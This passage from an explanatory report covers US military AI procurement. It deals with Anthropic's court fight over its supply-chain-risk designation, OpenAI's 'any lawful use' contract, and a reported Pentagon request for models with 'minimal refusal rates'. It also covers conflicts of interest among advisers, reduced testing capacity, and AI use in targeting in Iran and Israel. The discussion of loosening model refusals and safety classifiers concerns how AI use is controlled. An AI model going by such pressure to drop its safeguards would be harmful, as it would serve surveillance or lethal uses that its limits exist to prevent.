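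The judges drew opposite conclusions about speech from much the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that officials acted against it only when it rejected a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, because it tied the penalty to that term two days before Amodei publicly refused, but Michael's memo supports Lin, because he listed the publicity among his reasons. The refusal and the height of the public quarrel came in the same week, so timing alone cannot show which prompted the penalty.

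Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not address the speech question. She concluded from the statute's wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert products by deception. She did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" qualified, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Under the majority's interpretation, she warned, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a risk by definition. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

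Henderson's warning matters for other labs as well as Anthropic. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have legal grounds to exclude any lab that trains firm limits into a model, even if the lab is open about them. A written limit that isn't trained into the model is safer for the supplier but does less to restrain the military.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*,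 the government was expected to appeal it, and an appeal against her March order was already on hold in another court. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on business with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman later admitted the deal had been "rushed". OpenAI said it had ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But while Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and defined the limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that this leaves the government to interpret those limits.

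The main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban them, so a limit that refers to it adds little to what the Pentagon already requires of itself. OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which could matter because Trump has ordered a revision of the directive. If the wording works as OpenAI says, the 2023 version would continue to govern the use of its models. Outsiders can't check this without the contract's full text.

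After public criticism, Altman posted amendments on 2 March. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Another new sentence opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws" and forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for surveillance of Americans at home. Tillipman found two weaknesses in it:

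- The opening phrase may tie the ban to existing law. If the government decides that a form of monitoring is legal, it can argue that the contract allows it too.
- "Intentionally" makes the limit depend on the user's purpose. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the results include detailed profiles of Americans. The Pentagon could call those profiles incidental, even though the effect on the people concerned is the same.

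A supplier that disagrees with the government's interpretation has few quick remedies. Under ordinary federal contracts, it must usually keep working and seek money later. An other transaction agreement gives it whatever remedies the two sides negotiated. OpenAI could terminate the contract, but by then the disputed use would already have happened.

OpenAI's technical safeguards might stop a use before it happens. The company provides its models only through the cloud, controls what it calls its "safety stack", and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It can run and update classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests. This gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude on Pentagon systems. But if a classifier blocks something lawful, it conflicts with the "any lawful use" clause, and the published wording doesn't settle which prevails. Hegseth's January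 memo favors the clause. Altman told employees that they don't get to make operational decisions, and he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

A disputed document suggests that the Pentagon hoped to resolve this conflict with models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the document, a version of a contract released through a freedom of information lawsuit, which called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that the Pentagon and OpenAI signed on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had agreed to that version.

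OpenAI denies this, saying that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The government's lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. The agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out the text. The Intercept has a stake in the matter because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, though it disclosed the case.

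By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, and the only doubt is whether the company agreed. The request may be benign, since consumer chatbots refuse many tasks that are routine for an army, and Anthropic also loosened its restrictions for government users. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The document does not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, so it does not show which interpretation is right.

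In May 2026 the Pentagon reached further deals on "any lawful use" terms, which made it less dependent on any supplier that refuses them. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

### Microsoft's cutoff and the power of employees

A company can sometimes enforce its terms against a military. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft then disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

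Three advantages made this possible. Microsoft ran the servers, so it could see from its own business records what the customer was using without reading the customer's data. It could switch off particular services and keep the rest of the relationship. And Israel could not bar Microsoft from its home market, whereas the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's business with every American defense contractor. OpenAI's cloud arrangement gives it something like the first two advantages but not the third.

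Even so, Microsoft acted only after journalists published details from inside the project. A review it announced in May 2025 had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking its terms. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August article. The cutoff denied the unit one supplier but probably did not end the surveillance.

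Microsoft employees had protested the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft fired several of them, including some who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Their campaign kept managers' attention on the issue, but the evidence came from press reports. Google was less responsive. In 2024 it fired dozens of workers after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

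In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Tillipman attributed OpenAI's March amendments to this kind of public pressure, which included a user boycott, rather than to formal legal review. The pressure took effect within days, but OpenAI kept the "any lawful use" clause, and the Pentagon kept the power to interpret it. Employees have the most influence when a company fears losing staff or customers and the disputed term is public. They can do much less about classified use, which most of them never see.

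### What Congress and the Geneva talks could change

Legislation can bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses. Congress can also narrow what existing contracts allow as "any lawful use" by making particular uses unlawful. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would do this for autonomous weapons by making the directive's reviews and human control legal requirements.

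Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December 2026. The House and Senate have to agree on a single text, and they often drop provisions that only one chamber supports. The weapons provisions also would not address Anthropic's other objection, which concerns AI surveillance of Americans. Limiting that surveillance would require changes to privacy and intelligence law, which apply to much more than the Pentagon's weapons.

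Governments also returned to Geneva in 2026 for talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so any one country could block the result. Even if they agreed, the elements would bind only countries that later joined a treaty based on them. The talks have produced no binding treaty, and American policy on autonomous weapons still depends on the general law of war and a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

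## What conflicts of interest, fast buying and battlefield use show about oversight

The Pentagon writes most of its own rules for AI, so oversight depends heavily on who advises it and who checks the products it buys. Some of its advisers now work for its suppliers.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), three more joined in June 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the venture firm Sutter Hill, and Serkan Piantino, formerly of Reddit. Members can keep their civilian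 jobs. They serve at least 112 hours a year and may work remotely, as The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reported.

The Army says the first group of executives advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defenses against drones. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that they had also helped place software developers in units such as the 4th Infantry Division and worked on adapting self-driving technology for flying and seagoing robots.

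Accounts differ on what the ethics rules require of the four executives. In June 2025 Military.com reported, in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves*, that the four would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon and that there was almost no systematic oversight of the potential conflict of interest. An Army spokesman replied that they were "not making acquisition decisions". A year later another spokesman told DefenseScoop that the unit's members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, that lawyers review each task, and that the law bars members from selecting vendors. The Army may have tightened its rules after the criticism, or both accounts may be accurate if the officers avoid their companies' business while in uniform but pursue Pentagon contracts in their civilian jobs.

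Keeping members out of vendor selection addresses only a late stage of a purchase. Officials decide much earlier what kind of system the Army needs, and advice at that point can favor a class of products without naming a company. Federal conflict-of-interest law mainly covers a "particular matter", such as a contract or a lawsuit, and usually leaves out broad policy. Miller said that Sankar could not deal with any AI program in his reserve role and had helped with talent management instead. That is a real restriction on the member with perhaps the most obvious conflict, since he reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million.

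Outsiders cannot check this, because members' financial disclosures are confidential and the Army has not said publicly which officers work on which projects. The 4th Infantry Division, for example, was also testing a command network that Anduril and Palantir were building. Nothing public suggests that Sankar advised on that network, but outsiders have to rely on the Army's word.

Most of the nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com liked the idea of bringing in civilian technologists but objected to the missing safeguards. The Army could get much of the same expertise from people who had sold their holdings, though fewer senior executives would probably agree to serve. MeriTalk reported that on 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the officers might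 use nonpublic information to help their employers. The inspector general does not appear to have announced an investigation or published a reply.

### Earlier and wider conflicts

The Pentagon had faced a similar problem with Eric Schmidt. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on policy. The commission recommended doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year, to $32 billion in 2026. During those years Schmidt and organizations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times, as CNBC reported in October 2022 in a story that Newsio reposted. CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules.

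Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) asked the defense secretary whether Schmidt had received any waivers or instructions to recuse himself. She pointed to Rebellion Defense, a company backed by Schmidt's venture firm. The Air Force had made Rebellion one of many companies eligible for a program, with up to $950 million in work. Schmidt had disclosed at least some of his investments to the government, but Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that it withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure from the public. The commission also kept its meetings and records closed until EPIC, the privacy group where Winters worked, won a court order to open them.

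The commission's advice may still have been right, since plenty of people with no AI investments also thought the United States should spend more. But a conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check the advice, and secrecy about investments makes that harder.

The Pentagon bought advice as part of the contracts that the four frontier labs signed in July 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit. All four labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and the Pentagon could brief them on its "plans and strategies for future AI adoption". The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of future models, including their own, which Khlaaf criticized as a conflict of interest.

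The Pentagon can reduce that conflict by comparing the four forecasts, which should expose a lab that plays down a flaw in its own product. Comparison helps less with a bias that all four share, such as the belief that the military should buy more frontier AI. Firms outside the arrangement don't get the briefings. In a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI agreed to place engineers with US forces, potentially in combatant commands, which run military operations. The Pentagon blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

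The conflict of interest is more direct in Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Musk and Luckey help lead. McQue and Bowman (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that the project's recommendations on autonomous weapons could benefit Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's Anduril.

Flexible contracts can make conflicts of interest harder to spot. *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied* (Davis and Faturechi, 2026) describes two deals with the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. The Pentagon awarded the larger one, worth $281 million, without competition, for work with the office of George Kollitides, an official with ties to the firm. It used a contracting method normally meant for weapons prototypes, which let it bypass rules on disclosure and oversight. Kollitides left a related investment company after the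 reporters began looking into his finances. The contracts were for consulting, not AI, but the method resembles the other transaction agreements that the labs signed.

### Faster buying and fewer testers

Reformers have a good case that the old system is too slow for software. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) uses the F-35 fighter to show how procurement developed around hardware. The Air Force conceived the aircraft in the mid-1990s and received its first one in 2011. Some officials also want to force change among the prime contractors. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in May 2025 that he would count it a success if one of them went out of business within two years and the rest got stronger, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'*.

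The rules changed quickly after that complaint reached the Pentagon's leaders. In March 2025 Hegseth told software programs to use a faster buying route by default, along with commercial-style contracts and other transaction agreements. In November he gave new "portfolio" executives authority over groups of related programs, and said the Pentagon would accept an 85 percent solution and improve it later. Congress passed its own changes in December, including an increase from $2.5 million to $10 million in the contract value above which suppliers must usually certify their cost data. While the bill was pending, Gledhill had warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that it would weaken both price disclosure and testing requirements. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board followed in January 2026.

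A military can buy quickly and still maintain strong oversight. Goussac and Boulanin argue that buying in small, repeated steps gives a military more chances to test a product and settle who is responsible for it. A contract can also require the supplier to prove its claims. This works only if the military can test those claims itself, and the Pentagon has cut some of its capacity to do so.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 because the military services had an interest in seeing their own weapons pass tests. Hegseth called parts of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run most tests, but the office approves their plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress, and it now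 has about half the staff to do so. AI adds to the workload because a major model update can invalidate earlier results.

#### The Army's command network

An internal Army memo from September 2025 shows a check that worked. It concerned the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield data network that Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a contract worth about $100 million. According to Reuters, the Army official responsible for authorizing the system rated the prototype "very high risk" and wrote that "we cannot control who sees what". Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not record what users did. The Army also had not fully checked the outside applications on the network, one of which had 25 serious code flaws.

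The Army replied that the memo was part of its normal process for finding and fixing flaws, and officials said they had dealt with the main problems within weeks. Anduril called the report an outdated snapshot. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform.

If the Army's account is right, its security staff caught the faults while the network was still a prototype, much as reformers say fast development should work. The case also weakens the claim that software automatically makes war more accountable, because this system initially kept no usable record of its users' actions. The public knows about the case only because someone leaked the memo, so it is hard to judge how often such checks succeed or fail.

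#### Anduril's tests

The Wall Street Journal reported a series of Anduril failures in November 2025. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats using the company's software stopped responding and sat motionless in the water. Sailors warned in a report that lives could be at risk if the problems continued. In other tests, debris damaged the engine of an uncrewed jet, and an interceptor drone started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

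Anduril said that it expects failures and tests often to find them early. This is partly fair, since a failure in an exercise is less serious than one in combat, and the sailors who wrote the warning did what oversight requires. But the public record doesn't show whether anyone had the authority to delay the program until Anduril fixed the faults, or whether independent testers confirmed the fixes.

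### Palantir's platform and the replacement of Claude

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns, combines data from military sensors, commercial brokers and the open web with software that recommends targets, according to Toh and Mullins. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon has recently made Palantir's software its primary AI platform.

Palantir's position in the Army is also strong. In August 2025 the Army announced an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir software and services over ten years. The agreement merged 75 existing contracts. The Army did not commit to spending the full amount, and it expected discounts and less paperwork. Those savings may be real, but the agreement also makes Palantir the easiest choice whenever an Army office needs data software. A competitor's product must be good enough to justify a separate purchase and the cost of moving data and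 retraining staff. Toh and Mullins give another example of vendor lock-in, in which the Navy could not move a cloud system off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

Replacing Claude was the first big test of whether the Pentagon could drop a frontier lab. On 10 September 2026, over six months after Hegseth's order, Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models. Palantir's Maven work had switched "months ago", and he expected to finish the transition by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also admitted relying on a single model had been a mistake.

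In October Sankar called the switch complete, but Toh and Mullins doubted it, citing reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Their doubt carries somewhat less weight because at least two of those reports date from March, when the transition had barely begun. Michael and Sankar had later information but also an interest in calling the switch a success. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, but he gave no test results. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This is weak evidence about the models because the official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents.

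The Pentagon probably replaced Claude in most classified systems within about seven months. It is unknown whether the substitutes work as well. The switch supports Sankar's view that competition gives the buyer power, at least over models. We can learn little from it about Palantir, whose software let users change models. Stan reported that Sankar told CBS the ability to switch between models had driven his company's commercial growth. As models become easier to replace, the Pentagon may come to depend more on the platform that connects them.

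### AI targeting in Iran and Israel's operations

According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This use was compatible with Trump's order because the government had allowed six months to phase Claude out. Toh and Mullins cite other reporting that the Maven Smart System was used in the strikes on Iran and in earlier strikes in Iraq and Syria.

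The military's use of AI in targeting is therefore well documented, but much less is known about what the software did in particular strikes. "Target identification" could mean summarizing intelligence about a building that analysts had already chosen, or suggesting the building in the first place. A model's mistake would have very different consequences in the two cases.

On the first day of the war an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren, by The Intercept's count. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know. His answer fits the company's evidence in court that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses a deployed model. This lack of visibility seriously weakens the idea that suppliers can enforce limits on the use of their models. Even with proof that Maven had processed the target, the fault might still lie in outdated intelligence,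 a model's error, or an officer who had too little time to check.

The opposite claim, that AI spared Iranian civilians, is no better supported. Testing it would require comparing these strikes with similar ones planned without AI, counting both deaths per strike and the number of strikes. No such comparison appears to be public.

The evidence of use is more detailed for Israel. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was almost 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Intelligence staff used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, and could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. Microsoft acknowledged supplying AI and cloud services but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people. It later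 cut off some services over mass surveillance.

The Israeli military built its best-known targeting system, Lavender, itself. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the report is accurate, it is strong evidence that human approval can become a formality, but it isn't evidence that an American model chose those people. A more plausible role for an American model is translation. A mistranslated phone call could make an innocent person look suspicious, and a hurried officer might not notice the error.

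### Ukraine as a testing ground

Companies often describe weapons used in Ukraine as battle-tested. The war exposes products to conditions that a test range can rarely match, especially Russian jamming of radio and satellite signals. Anduril's Ghost surveillance drones struggled with that jamming, and the company says it used the experience to build a better version. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that some crashed or missed their targets, according to The Wall Street Journal.

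Combat had exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed or failed to correct. Yet in March 2025 Britain announced a purchase of nearly £30 million of Altius drones for Ukraine. Anduril may have fixed the drones by then, but neither government published results showing that. Soldiers who stop using a bad drone protect their own unit, but someone has to record the failure and pass it on to protect later buyers.

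Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, has had similar trouble. It agreed to supply Ukraine with thousands of attack drones, first the HF-1 and then the HX-2, whose software is meant to keep the drone on target after jamming cuts its link to the operator. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported complaints that the HF-1 was overpriced and its software unreliable. Helsing rejected the criticism. Outsiders can't tell whether the complaints reflect a bad product or a few bad batches without published figures on how many drones were delivered, how many were launched and how many hit their targets.

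Europe's public argument about Helsing has mostly been about whether Europe should build such drones. In June 2025 Daniel Ek, the co-founder of Spotify, led a €600 million investment in the company, and several bands, including Massive Attack, moved to pull their music from Spotify in protest. Supporters see Helsing as a way for Europe to depend less on American weapons. The drones' performance in Ukraine cannot settle this argument. It also gives little evidence of how well they distinguish soldiers from civilians, since attack drones often fly over front lines that most civilians have left, and a drone that performs well there could still be dangerous in a city.
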